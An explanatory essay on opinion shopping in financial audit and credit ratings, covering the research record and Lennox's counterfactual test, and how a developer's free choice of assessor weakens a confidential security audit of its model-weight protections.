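# Opinion Shopping: Choosing an Auditor for a Favorable Opinion, and What It Means for Confidential Security Audits of AI Developers

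## What is opinion shopping, and why might a confidential audit invite it?

Opinion shopping means seeking, keeping or dismissing an auditor to get a more favorable opinion than another auditor would give. The term comes from financial reporting, where American regulators have worried about the practice since the 1960s. It can arise wherever a company picks and pays its own auditor, as AI developers do when they hire outside firms to examine their security. Developers have good reasons to keep the detailed findings secret, so the public may learn little more than the conclusion. How much outsiders should trust that conclusion depends partly on how easily the developer could have shopped for a favorable one.

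### What an audit opinion is and who relies on it

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and their pay and jobs may depend on how those statements look. Shareholders and lenders cannot check the books themselves, so an outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks them and publishes a short opinion on whether the statements are fair. The US Supreme Court held in 1984 that the auditor "owes ultimate allegiance to the corporation's creditors and stockholders". Peters, then a commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, quoted that ruling in her speech *The Accounting Profession* (1985) to remind accountants whom they serve.

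The best result for a company is a clean opinion, which accountants call "unqualified". *AS 3101*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, lets an auditor give one after concluding that the financial statements as a whole are fair "in all material respects". A problem is material, roughly, if it would change a reasonable investor's view of the company. A clean opinion doesn't guarantee that the business will survive, though some readers think it does, according to GAO's *CPA Audit Quality* (1989), a report by the audit arm of Congress.

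An auditor who cannot call the financial statements fair without reservation gives a modified opinion, and PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) defines three kinds. In a qualified opinion, the auditor finds the statements fair except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that they are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion, for instance because the company withheld evidence. Much of the research on opinion shopping concerns a further warning, the going-concern opinion, in which the auditor doubts that the company can stay in business over the coming year.

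Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has also called for an auditor's opinion on internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors before they reach the accounts. This is the closest thing in accounting to a security assessment, because the auditor judges whether safeguards work. The auditor must give an adverse opinion if even one "material weakness" remains at year-end. A "significant deficiency", one grade less serious, is reported only to management and the audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, point out that auditors can honestly disagree about which grade a flaw deserves, and that a company could exploit this disagreement.

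Companies have strong reasons to want a favorable opinion. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, cites research linking unfavorable opinions to falling share prices and difficulty raising capital, and adds that managers may lose pay or their jobs. Managers who own shares also lose money when the price falls. The SEC has generally accepted only unqualified opinions in the filings that securities laws require. Rietberg (1988), in the law review study *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping*, inferred that in most disputes the company and auditor keep negotiating over the accounts until the auditor feels able to sign. As a result, few modified opinions reach the public, and outsiders rarely see how hard the company pushed.

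### The company pays its examiner

Under the client-pays model, the company being audited chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can usually end the relationship for any reason. The auditor therefore has to serve both a public that wants an accurate opinion and a client that wants a clean one.

In the 1980s price competition made it harder for auditors to refuse the clients who paid them. Rietberg describes Biotech Capital, a small New York investment company that had been paying its auditor between $40,000 and $45,000 a year. When it invited bids from four large firms, the winner offered to do the work for $12,500. Audits at such prices made sense partly because they brought in consulting work, so an auditor who upset a client could lose far more than the audit fee. Between 1982 and 1984 the eight largest accounting firms, known as the Big Eight, increased their consulting revenue by a third,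 from $625 million to $830 million, while their revenue from accounting and auditing grew by 14 percent.

Concern for their reputation discourages auditors from favoring clients. A firm's signature is worth buying only while investors trust it, and companies that want credibility tend to hire auditors who have it. The client-pays model therefore creates a temptation that some auditors will resist, and how many give in is an empirical question.

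### What counts as shopping

The SEC defines opinion shopping as looking for an auditor "willing to support a proposed accounting treatment" that serves the company's reporting goals even though it might get in the way of reliable reporting. This definition appears in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a research summary from the European Corporate Governance Institute. It also covers a company that already expects a clean opinion but wants an auditor who will let it assume, say, that its machines will last fifteen years instead of ten, which spreads their cost over more years and raises this year's profit.

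Dismissing an auditor is the most visible form of opinion shopping. In a case that the SEC decided in 1984, two savings and loan companies disagreed with their auditors over how to account for certain mortgage securities, and replaced them with a firm that let the companies defer losses to later years. The new auditors never asked their predecessors about the dispute, although professional standards required them to. The SEC barred two of the firm's partners for three years from work involving companies that file with the agency, and barred a third partner from all auditing and consulting for public companies.

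A company can also ask other audit firms for their views before it hires one. Broadview Financial, a savings and loan holding company, sold some undeveloped land and booked a $4 million fee on the deal as revenue. The buyer had paid the fee out of a loan from Broadview. When Broadview's auditors discovered this, they wanted the accounts restated. Broadview resisted and, as Peters described it, went to four other Big Eight firms until it found one that would accept its treatment of the fee. In 1985 Broadview settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying wrongdoing, and restated its accounts.

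A company can also shop for an opinion without changing audit firms. It can threaten to switch firms, which Rietberg thought even harder to prove than shopping that ends in a switch. Even without a threat, an auditor may feel pressure if it knows a rival would sign. The company can ask for a different partner or move the work to another of the firm's offices, and the opinion will still carry the same firm's name. It can also keep an auditor it knows to be lenient. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019), a summary of later research, counts this as opinion shopping, along with switching to a lenient auditor.

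Finally, a company can narrow the scope of the audit. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit, and the auditor, not the client, is responsible for describing the scope. The standard does allow deliberately limited assignments, such as reporting on the balance sheet alone, provided that the client gives full access to the information behind it. It is fairly easy to tell a limited audit from an obstructed one when the subject is a balance sheet, which has a fixed form. It is much harder when the subject is a company's security, because someone first has to decide which systems to include.

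Defenders of the profession have compared opinion shopping to a patient seeking a second medical opinion. Rietberg accepts that accounting involves judgment and that managers may fairly want to hear how another expert would treat a difficult transaction, but thinks the comparison fails. Unlike a patient who wants to learn what is wrong, a shopper has already settled on the answer and wants somebody respectable to endorse it. The patient also bears the consequences of a bad diagnosis, while an auditor's mistake mainly harms investors and lenders who took no part in choosing the auditor.

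### Why a change of auditor proves little

Most companies that change auditors probably have ordinary reasons. A growing company may outgrow a small local firm, or enter a business that its auditor does not understand. Two companies that merge rarely need two auditors. Managers may want someone new to examine their controls, or may not get along with their current auditors. Above all, another firm may be cheaper.

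In the 1980s, when the SEC began looking seriously at opinion shopping, it was hard to separate companies' motives for changing auditors. The number of public companies changing auditors in a year rose by 75 percent between 1981 and 1984, but about 70 percent of the companies that switched in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service, and mergers accounted for another 20 percent of changes. Peters conceded that many switches were purely commercial. She still believed there was a significant amount of shopping, partly because some companies admitted switching to get a more favorable accounting treatment.

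Of the companies that changed auditors over those three years, 19 percent had recently received some kind of qualified opinion, and none gave that as its reason for leaving. The stated reasons deserve some suspicion, since a company that was shopping would naturally cite fees. The other 81 percent may also include shoppers, because a company that expects a bad opinion can dismiss its auditor before receiving it. To detect shopping, researchers have to estimate what the dismissed auditor would have written, and they have found ways to do this.

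### The confidential security audit

An AI developer's model weights, the files of numbers that hold a trained model, are often the asset that most needs protection. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Customers, investors and governments want to know whether the developer protects these files well. An assessor, an outside party that examines the developer's security, can find out.

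Publishing everything the assessor learns would be dangerous because the findings may reveal which suppliers the developer uses, how its defenses work and where they are weak. Even showing them to the assessor carries some risk. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a cloud security review and later used it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. The usual compromise is to keep the full report confidential while the developer publishes an attestation letter, a short statement of the assessor's conclusion.

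Technology companies already work in much this way. They advertise that they have passed an examination against SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two widely used security standards, but show the report only to people who sign a nondisclosure agreement. Similarly, a nuclear plant operator may announce that its peers have reviewed a plant, but the results stay private. Homewood and colleagues judge that such an announcement alone gives outsiders only minimal assurance. A published summary would give more, though readers might suspect the company of picking the flattering parts. One remedy is to have the reviewer write the summary.

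Whoever writes the letter, a reader cannot tell from it how many assessors the developer approached, whether it dismissed one, or what earlier drafts contained. The contract would show some of this, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers and assessors almost always negotiate their terms privately and that regulators and the public rarely see them. Developers can strongly influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that assess AI developers, want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

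Scope matters especially because an auditor's letter can be accurate but address only a very narrow question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of developers' published safety policies, records that Anthropic promised roughly yearly outside reviews but confined them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". OpenAI required outside validation of its security controls but did not commit to an outside audit of whether it followed its own policy. Both limits were public, but in each case the developer decided what outsiders would review.

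Assessors also have less settled guidance here than accountants do. Conventional security auditing is mature, but Brundage and colleagues consider methods for judging the protection of model weights far less developed. Two competent assessors could look at the same arrangements and honestly reach different conclusions, which gives a developer seeking a favorable opinion a reason to ask more than one.

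In an invented case, a developer called Larkspur hires an assessor in January to examine how it guards its weights. The assessor's opinion letter is due at the end of June, when a large customer will decide whether to sign a contract. In April the assessor reports in a draft that eleven engineers can copy the weights from a research cluster without approval, and says it will not give a clean opinion until that changes. Larkspur answers that it plans to retire the cluster next year anyway. In May it ends the engagement, citing cost, and describes the cluster to two other firms before hiring either. One would insist on the same fix, but the other is willing to examine only the systems that serve customers, which excludes the cluster. Larkspur hires the second firm, which signs a letter on June 28 stating that controls over "production model weights" worked effectively.

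Every word of the letter may be true, but the customer never hears of the first assessor, the April draft, or the firm that would have insisted, and may not realize how much the word "production" excludes. Switching late also helped Larkspur. Lennox suggests that companies may shop late because by then they can predict what their current auditor will write, and because a new auditor has less time to find problems.

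Suppose instead that the first assessor had merged in May with a company that sells Larkspur its computers, and had stepped down because it was no longer independent. Larkspur hurries to find a replacement, and the new firm examines everything, including the cluster, which Larkspur has by then repaired. The customer again receives a short, clean letter at the end of June. How much the customer should discount the letter depends partly on how likely each of the two histories is, but the letter doesn't show which one occurred.

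## How much does a free choice of assessor weaken a clean letter?

Larkspur's customer could work out how far to trust a clean letter if it knew how accurate assessors are and how many the developer had tried. In an invented example, 700 of 1,000 developers have adequate security and 300 do not. Each hires one assessor, and assessors pass 95 percent of the adequate developers and 20 percent of the inadequate ones.

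Of the 700 adequate developers, 665 get a clean letter (700 × 0.95). So do 60 of the 300 inadequate ones (300 × 0.20), and these are false passes. About 92 percent of the 725 clean letters are therefore deserved (665 ÷ 725). By Bayes' rule, the standard method of revising a probability in light of new evidence, a reader who was 70 percent confident that a developer was adequate before seeing its clean letter should now be about 92 percent confident.

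### What hidden attempts do to the letter

Suppose any developer that fails can try a second assessor and then a third, and outsiders never hear about the failures. An inadequate developer fails all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, so 49 percent of inadequate developers, or 146 of the 300, end up with a letter. Nearly all of the 700 adequate developers get one too, since only about one in 8,000 would fail three times in a row. Of the 846 letters, 700 are deserved, so a reader should be 83 percent confident that a developer with a letter is adequate.

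With ten attempts, an inadequate developer has a 0.8^10, or about 10.7 percent, chance of failing every time. About 268 of the 300 inadequate developers therefore get a clean letter, and the reader's confidence falls to 700 ÷ 968, or 72 percent, which is two percentage points higher than it would be without the letter.

| Attempts allowed | Adequate developers with a letter | Inadequate developers with a letter | Reader's confidence |
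|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 36% | 87% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 49% | 83% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 78% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 89% | 72% |

The more attempts a developer makes, the more strongly the lack of a letter indicates that it is inadequate. After ten attempts, only 32 developers have no letter, and almost certainly all of them are inadequate. But they are barely a tenth of the inadequate developers.

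Shopping also harms developers that never do it. A clean letter warrants 92 percent confidence if the developer hired only one assessor, but a reader who cannot tell that developer from those that shop will give the letter 83 percent. The loss of confidence also depends on how common shopping is. If only one developer in five were willing to make up to three attempts, and the rest stopped at one, confidence would be about 90 percent.

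### Shared methods, costs and lenient firms

The table's figures are calculated as if each assessor judged independently. Real assessors may use the same checklists and so make the same mistakes, which gives a shopper less to gain from a second try. Suppose that all assessors would reach the same verdict on a developer half the time and judge independently the other half. Three hidden attempts would then lower confidence to 87 percent rather than the table's 83, and ten would lower it to 81 rather than 72. But shared methods also make an honest second assessment less useful, because the second assessor will miss whatever the first one missed.

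Fees may deter shopping less than one would expect. If a clean letter is worth $10 million in contracts and an assessment costs $500,000, a developer with inadequate security and a 20 percent chance of passing can expect a return of $2 million on that fee. If it fails, its chance with the next independent firm is the same, so another attempt is still worth the fee. A fee above $2 million would deter a second attempt, but it would have deterred the first as well. Time is probably the tighter limit. If each assessment takes two months, a developer with six months to spare can make three attempts. It can save time and money by ending an engagement at the draft stage, or by describing its problem to several firms before hiring any, as Larkspur did.

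A developer that knows which assessor is lenient does not need to try several. If an assessor passes half of all inadequate developers, hiring it once gives an inadequate developer about the same chance of a clean letter as trying three ordinary assessors in sequence. A reader who cannot recognize the lenient firm should be about 82 percent confident that a developer with a letter obtained this way is adequate.

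### Why complex products reward shopping

Economists developed much of the theory of opinion shopping by studying credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's give bonds based on how likely they are to default. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) describe how a bond's issuer sees the proposed rating and typically pays only if it wants the rating published. They quote Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, who conceded that the market doesn't know "who's seen certain transactions but wasn't hired to rate those deals".

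Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, for most of that time without obvious rating inflation. Skreta and Veldkamp argued in 2009 that inflation emerged because assets had become more complex. Their argument holds even if every agency is honest. Honest agencies nearly agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by picking the best rating, but it can gain more when the asset is complex and their ratings differ.

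Suppose an asset deserves a score of 70, and each of three agencies independently errs upward or downward with equal odds. At least one of them errs upward seven times in eight. The highest of the three scores averages 71.5 if the errors are 2 points and 77.5 if they are 10 points, even though no agency has deliberately inflated its score.

Bolton and colleagues' model also includes investors. Some are "trusting" and take a rating at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay barely depends on the result. Others are sophisticated and allow for the issuer's incentives. Each agency receives a signal about whether an investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90 percent, a bad investment has a 10 percent chance of a good signal from one agency and a 19 percent chance of at least one from two. At 70 percent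 accuracy, the chances are 30 and 51 percent, so a second agency helps the issuer of a bad investment much more when ratings are imprecise.

The model's most surprising result is that two truthful agencies can leave the market worse off than one. An issuer with one good and one bad rating publishes only the good one and may set a price that only trusting investors will pay, so the information in the bad rating is wasted. The result requires enough trusting investors, because issuers can't exploit those who realize that a bad rating may have been withheld. Two truthful agencies are also better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. But the model undercuts the assumption that a larger choice of examiners leads to better examination.

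Because the methods Brundage and colleagues described are immature, the security of model weights looks more like the complex asset than the simple one. If so, a developer seeking a favorable letter has more to gain from approaching several assessors than a company with ordinary accounts has from approaching several auditors.

### What disclosure would recover

Repeated attempts do harm because readers can't see them. If every engagement and its result were public in the example of 1,000 developers with up to three attempts each, readers could tell which of the 846 clean letters followed a failure. For the 725 letters from a first attempt, a reader could be 92 percent confident that the developer is adequate, just as if shopping did not exist. Another 81 letters follow one failure, and only 33 of these belong to adequate developers, so confidence in them should be 41 percent. For the last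 40, which follow two failures, it should be 4 percent. About six letters in seven would regain their full value, and readers would learn to distrust the rest. Developers would also have less reason to try again, since a letter that followed a failure would impress few customers.

A list of engagements that doesn't say why each one ended would help less, because some assessors leave for innocent reasons, like the one in the second Larkspur history that merged with a supplier. Suppose a tenth of engagements end that way before any verdict. If outsiders see that a first assessor left but not why, they should put 66 percent confidence in the second assessor's clean letter. If they knew the reason, they could put 92 percent confidence in the letter when the first assessor had merged and 41 percent when it had failed the developer.

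Bolton and colleagues reached a similar view about credit ratings. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront, whatever the rating turned out to be. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but an issuer can still bury a rating it dislikes unless every rating must be published. An agency that is paid regardless may also not bother with careful analysis, so Bolton and colleagues wanted a regulator to oversee the agencies' methods as well. They acknowledged that a disclosure rule can reach only explicit shopping. An issuer that sounds out agencies informally before signing a contract, or goes straight to a lenient one, has nothing to disclose.

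### Pressure on an auditor who stays

A company can also get the opinion it wants from the auditor it already has, and then even a complete list of engagements would show one auditor and one clean opinion. In 1981, the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo published the classic account of why an auditor might give in. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out her reasoning and some objections to it.

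DeAngelo assumed that an audit is expensive the first time and cheaper afterwards, once the firm knows the client. For example, an audit might cost the firm $500,000 in the first year and $300,000 in each of the next four, and switching to a new firm might cost the client $100,000 in staff time. The incumbent can then charge $350,000 in the later years with little risk that a rival will undercut it. It earns $50,000 a year more than the work costs, a surplus that economists call a quasi-rent. Firms bidding for the first year expect to earn this $200,000 later, so competition drives their bids down to about $300,000, well below cost. Accountants call this underpricing "low-balling".

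Once the auditor has the client, it would lose $200,000 of future profit if the client dismissed it. A threat of dismissal is credible only if a more favorable opinion is worth more to the client than the cost of switching, and if another firm would probably give one.

A clean letter is weaker evidence if the assessor gives in to developers even occasionally. Suppose an assessor would fail 80 percent of inadequate developers on its own judgment, but gives in and passes a quarter of those. Inadequate developers then pass 40 percent of the time instead of 20, and a reader's confidence that a developer with a clean letter is adequate should fall from 92 percent to 85.

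An auditor caught pleasing one client may lose others, so DeAngelo did not conclude that auditors usually give in. If refusing raises the chance of dismissal by half, it might cost the auditor an expected $100,000. A false pass might have a 5 percent chance of coming to light, after which a fifth of the firm's other clients would leave. If the firm has 100 other clients worth $200,000 each, it would lose $4 million if exposed, which makes the expected loss $200,000, and it should refuse. A firm with ten such clients has an expected loss of only $20,000 and is better off giving in. Simunic and Stein describe the profits from all the other clients as a "collateral bond" for honesty. Because large audit firms have more of these profits to lose, DeAngelo expected them to be more independent than small ones.

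Legal liability also discourages false passes. A 5 percent chance of paying $2 million in damages adds $100,000 to the expected cost of a false pass, enough to make even the small firm refuse. Credit-rating agencies long avoided most of this liability because courts tended to accept that ratings were protected opinions. Bolton and colleagues expected that ending the agencies' immunity would make truthful ratings more likely.

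Both restraints depend on the false pass being discovered. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell, once a bond has defaulted, whether the agency had lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". It would be even more extreme for a confidential security audit, because thieves may copy a model's weights without anyone noticing, and even after a known theft outsiders would need the full report to learn whether the assessor had seen the weakness. If the chance of exposure is 1 percent instead of 5, the expected reputational loss for the firm with 100 other clients is $40,000, and it too is better off giving in.

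The theory has had a mixed record in financial audit. Simunic and Stein objected that it depends on auditors' costs falling substantially after the first year, which nobody had shown. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether individual offices of audit firms are more lenient with the large clients they depend on, and found the reverse. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion. Larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting adjustments that give managers room to shape reported profits. The study attributes this caution to auditors protecting their reputations.

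Evidence for underpricing has also weakened. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, reviewed 34 recent studies, 27 of which had found significant discounts in the year a company changed auditors. But US companies have to disclose only the new auditor's fee for that year, and the new auditor has usually worked for only part of it. Using 3,102 first-year audits from 2004 to 2015, Barua and colleagues corrected for the missing months and found that new auditors charged more than usual. Some companies may still have received discounts, but these had no detectable link to worse audits. Bids like the $12,500 one for Biotech Capital may have been specific to the price wars of the 1980s.

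This doesn't rule out the pressure that DeAngelo described. Future profit should be what tempts a rational auditor to go easy on a client, and it can exist without a first-year discount. Regulators have worried that an auditor who underpriced the first year will go easy on the client to recoup the loss, but as Barua and colleagues point out, a rational firm ignores money it has already lost. They cite a later model by Chan in which audit firms compete on specialized skill as well as price, and so need not discount to win clients. Such a specialist would still have future fees to lose.

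### When the company is right and the auditor is wrong

In DeAngelo's model, the auditor is tempted to give a client a better opinion than it deserves. Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, considers a company that knows more about its own condition than its auditor does. Dye finds that if the two have the same information and can convey it through the financial statements, the company generally does not replace the auditor. If the company knows more and the statements reflect only what the auditor knows, the company replaces the auditor for judging it too harshly, and this becomes likelier as the company's information improves and the auditor's worsens. Dye also explains low first-year fees by their effect on how auditors report, rather than by the cost of starting work on a new client.

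How often a developer is right to dispute a failed assessment depends on how often assessors fail developers with adequate security. In the invented figures, 275 developers fail their first assessment, and 35 of them (13 percent) have adequate security. If assessors instead passed only 60 percent of adequate developers, which is conceivable while their methods are immature, 280 adequate developers would fail along with 240 inadequate ones, so more than half of the failures would be mistakes.

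Under those harsher assessors, a ban on second attempts would do real harm to adequate developers. With one attempt, 60 percent of them get a clean letter, and a reader can be 88 percent confident that a developer with a clean letter is adequate. With two hidden attempts, 84 percent of them get one, and the reader's confidence falls only to 84 percent. Allowing a second attempt but disclosing the first verdict would keep most of the gain, although a developer wrongly failed the first time would still have to explain that verdict.

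Both accounts predict that companies that replace their auditors will tend to get better opinions, so an improvement after a switch cannot by itself show which account is right. If companies are escaping deserved criticism, the new auditors' clean opinions should turn out wrong unusually often, and companies should get their way most easily with auditors who would lose a lot if one client left and little if they were exposed. On Dye's account, the companies that leave should be healthier than their old auditors believed, and later events should bear out the new opinions. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (Chen, Francis and Hou, 2017) reports that later events did so for companies that moved between offices of one audit firm. Going-concern opinions suit this test well because it is usually clear within a year or so whether the company survived.

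## Do companies get better opinions by changing audit firms?

If opinion shopping works, companies that change auditors should get better opinions than if they had stayed. The first studies found little sign of this. *Do publicly traded companies engage in opinion shopping* (Desai, Kidwell and colleagues, 2024) traces the question back to 1982, when Chow and Rice reported that companies that switched after a qualified opinion were no less likely to receive another than companies that stayed. In 1986 Smith looked at 139 auditor changes that followed an opinion other than a clean one and suspected shopping in only five, according to *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014).

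In 1994 Krishnan found that auditors had judged the companies that switched more strictly than those that stayed, which apparently gave the switchers a reason to leave. But the new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones. These findings led some researchers to call opinion shopping futile.

### Why last year's opinion is the wrong comparison

Lennox argued that comparing a company's opinions before and after a switch could not show whether switching helped. A switch helps if the new auditor's opinion is better than the one the old auditor would have given in the same year, and last year's opinion may be a poor guide to that. Suppose a company received a clean opinion last year and has since lost its biggest customer. Its auditor now has a 60 percent chance of giving a modified opinion, and a rival has a 30 percent chance. Switching would halve the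 company's risk. But a researcher who compares this year's opinion with last year's will see no improvement, and will have a 30 percent chance of seeing the opinion get worse.

The comparison can also make shopping look successful when nobody shopped. A company that received a going-concern opinion and then raised new money might get a clean opinion from any auditor. If it happened to switch auditors that year, the new auditor would look lenient.

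Studies of opinion shopping should also include companies that keep their auditors, because a company may look around, find that its present auditor is the most lenient available, and stay. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, studied British companies and found that leaving out those that kept their auditors led to the mistaken conclusion that none had shopped successfully.

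### The counterfactual opinion test

Lennox's solution was to predict two opinions for every company, one from its old auditor and one from a new auditor, and then to ask whether the difference helps explain which companies dismiss their auditors. This counterfactual opinion test uses two equations. Slightly simplified, the first is:

> chance of a modified opinion = Φ(a + b × modified last year + c × condition + d × new auditor + e × new auditor × modified last year)

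"Modified last year" is 1 if the company received a modified opinion last year and 0 otherwise. "New auditor" is 1 if the company has a new auditor and 0 otherwise. "Condition" stands for several measures, such as profit, debt, size and growth, each with its own weight. In this probit model, the terms in brackets add up to a score, which Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts to a probability. A score of zero gives a probability of 50 percent, and lower scores give lower probabilities.

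The researcher estimates the weights from the opinions that companies actually received, then applies the equation twice to each company, with "new auditor" set first to 0 and then to 1. The results are P(old), the chance of a modified opinion if the company stays, and P(new), the chance if it switches. They go into the second equation:

> chance of dismissal = Φ(f + g × [P(old) − P(new)] + h × other reasons for leaving)

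A g greater than zero means that companies dismiss their auditors more often when a new auditor seems less likely to give a modified opinion. Lennox takes this as evidence that companies succeed in shopping for opinions.

An invented company, Fernhill, illustrates how the equations work with the weights Lennox estimated for the United States. A modified opinion last year adds 2.07 to the score. Changing auditors adds 0.17, but if last year's opinion was modified, it also subtracts 0.85, for a net change of −0.68. Fernhill is small and unprofitable, so its condition and the constant a together add up to −1.3.

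If Fernhill received a modified opinion last year, staying with its auditor gives it a score of 0.77, or a 78 percent chance of another modified opinion. Switching lowers the score to 0.09 and the chance to 54 percent, a difference of 24 percentage points.

Lennox estimated g at 1.77. Suppose the constant f and Fernhill's other reasons for leaving add up to a score of −1.7. Without the gap, Fernhill would have a 4.5 percent chance of dismissing its auditor. The gap adds 0.43 to that score and raises the chance to about 10 percent. After a clean opinion, a switch would make a modified opinion slightly more likely, so Fernhill would be a little more inclined to stay.

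| Fernhill's opinion last year | Chance of a modified opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | Gap | Chance that it dismisses its auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified | 78% | 54% | 24 points | 10% |
| Clean | 10% | 13% | −3 points | 4% |

### What Lennox found

Lennox's study of British companies from 1988 to 1994 found that they would have received modified opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. This contradicted the American research, but the two countries also had different disclosure rules. American companies had to promptly report a change of auditor, along with any recent disagreement or modified opinion, while British companies did not have to notify the stock exchange of a change. Opinion shopping might therefore have worked in Britain but not in the United States.

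Lennox tested this by applying the same method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. The sample contained 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals. It excluded resignations because the auditor makes that decision. About 7 percent of the opinions were modified, mostly going-concern opinions. The gap between the two predicted opinions strongly predicted dismissal, so the earlier disagreement probably came from the methods rather than the rules.

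Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17 percent. In those cases the new auditor's predicted chance of giving a modified opinion was on average 18 percentage points lower than the old auditor's. In the other 686 dismissals it was 1.7 points higher. Across all 828 dismissals, switching lowered the chance by an average of less than 2 points, which helps explain why researchers who looked at all switches together had found so little effect.

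The timing of the dismissals provides some independent support, because the equations do not use it. The dismissals that Lennox attributed to shopping came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for the others. The medians were 28 and 85 days. A shopper may wait to see what the old auditor will write, want to leave the new one little time to find problems, or need longer to find someone compliant. But troubled companies may also switch late for innocent reasons, such as a long and difficult audit one year delaying the choice of auditor for the next.

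Lower audit fees were another possible explanation, but Lennox could not control for them because companies did not publish them at the time. Only 163 of the companies that dismissed an auditor gave a reason, and 55 of those mentioned lower fees. Removing all 163 from the sample hardly changed the result. This is mildly reassuring, although companies that gave no reason may have wanted lower fees too.

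### What the 17 percent means

The 17 percent figure is cruder than it sounds. In the equation Lennox used to make the predictions, a new auditor changes the score by −0.68 for every company that received a modified opinion last year and by +0.17 for every company that received a clean one. Profit, debt and size change how wide the gap between the two auditors is, but not which one is predicted to be more favorable. Lennox attributed a dismissal to shopping whenever the prediction was more favorable under the new auditor, so the 142 dismissals counted this way are simply those that followed a modified opinion.

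The estimate is very close to a figure from the 1980s, when 19 percent of companies that changed auditors had recently received some kind of qualified opinion. Nobody knew then whether those companies had gained anything by leaving. Lennox later showed that companies switched auditors more often after a modified opinion, and that those that switched were less likely to receive another than similar companies that stayed.

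Shopping may have caused fewer than 17 percent of the dismissals, because some of the 142 companies would have dismissed their auditors anyway. Fernhill's chance of dismissing its auditor was 4.5 percent without the gap and about 10 percent with it, so the gap accounts for a little over half of the dismissals expected from companies like Fernhill. If the same were true of all 142, shopping would have caused about 80 dismissals, or 10 percent of the total.

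The figure could also be too low. It leaves out companies that had a clean opinion last year and dismiss their auditor to avoid their first modified one. It also leaves out companies that get the opinion they want by threatening to leave, and those that already expect a clean opinion but shop for more generous accounting. If Larkspur, the AI developer that left its assessor after reading a critical draft, had received a clean letter the year before, this version of the test would not have counted its switch as opinion shopping.

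The 17 percent is also a share of dismissals, which are rare. The 142 cases make up less than 1 percent of the 19,273 annual decisions in the sample. A company counted as a shopper did not necessarily get a clean opinion. Fernhill would have had a more than 50 percent chance of receiving another modified opinion after switching.

### What the equations can't see

The test depends on comparing companies that are alike in everything except their choice of auditor. Lennox could match them only on public information, while managers and auditors know much more. Suppose 200 companies received a modified opinion last year. Half are recovering in ways their accounts do not yet show, and each of these has a 60 percent chance of a clean opinion from any auditor. The other half each have a 20 percent chance. If 20 of the recovering companies and 10 of the others change auditors, 47 percent of the switchers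 will get clean opinions, compared with 39 percent of those that stay.

In this example every auditor applies the same standard, yet new auditors look more lenient. If companies with modified opinions also change auditors more often than other companies, as they did in Lennox's data, the second equation will indicate shopping. Private information can just as easily hide real shopping. If the companies that switch are in worse financial condition than their accounts suggest, even a lenient new auditor may give many of them modified opinions.

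A related problem is that the first equation's estimates of what new auditors do come from companies that chose to switch. A company may switch only if it finds a firm willing to give a favorable opinion, and stay if its search fails. The prediction for a company that stayed could then be based on a lenient auditor that the company could not find.

To get around these problems, later researchers checked whether companies' new opinions and accounts held up after the switch.

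### Shopping after Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave audit committees direct responsibility for hiring auditors and created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms, which might have made shopping harder. Choi and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to 30,333 annual observations of American companies from 2004 to 2012. They attributed 1,004 of the 2,524 auditor changes in this sample, or 40 percent, to shopping.

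This does not mean that shopping had more than doubled since Lennox's study, because Choi and colleagues measured it differently. They considered only going-concern opinions, and at first they included auditors' resignations as well as dismissals. They also let the effect of a new auditor vary with the company's size, debt and other features, so even a company with a clean opinion the year before could count as a shopper. At least 450 of the 1,004 had received no going-concern opinion the year before, and only 83 moved from a going-concern opinion to a clean one.

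The unadjusted figures look much like those from the early studies. Among companies with a going-concern opinion the previous year, 82 percent of those that changed auditors received a second one, compared with 84 percent of those that didn't. Only 554 of these companies changed auditors, so the two-point difference could be due to chance. The evidence for opinion shopping therefore comes mainly from the model's adjustments for the companies' condition and from what happened to their accounts afterwards.

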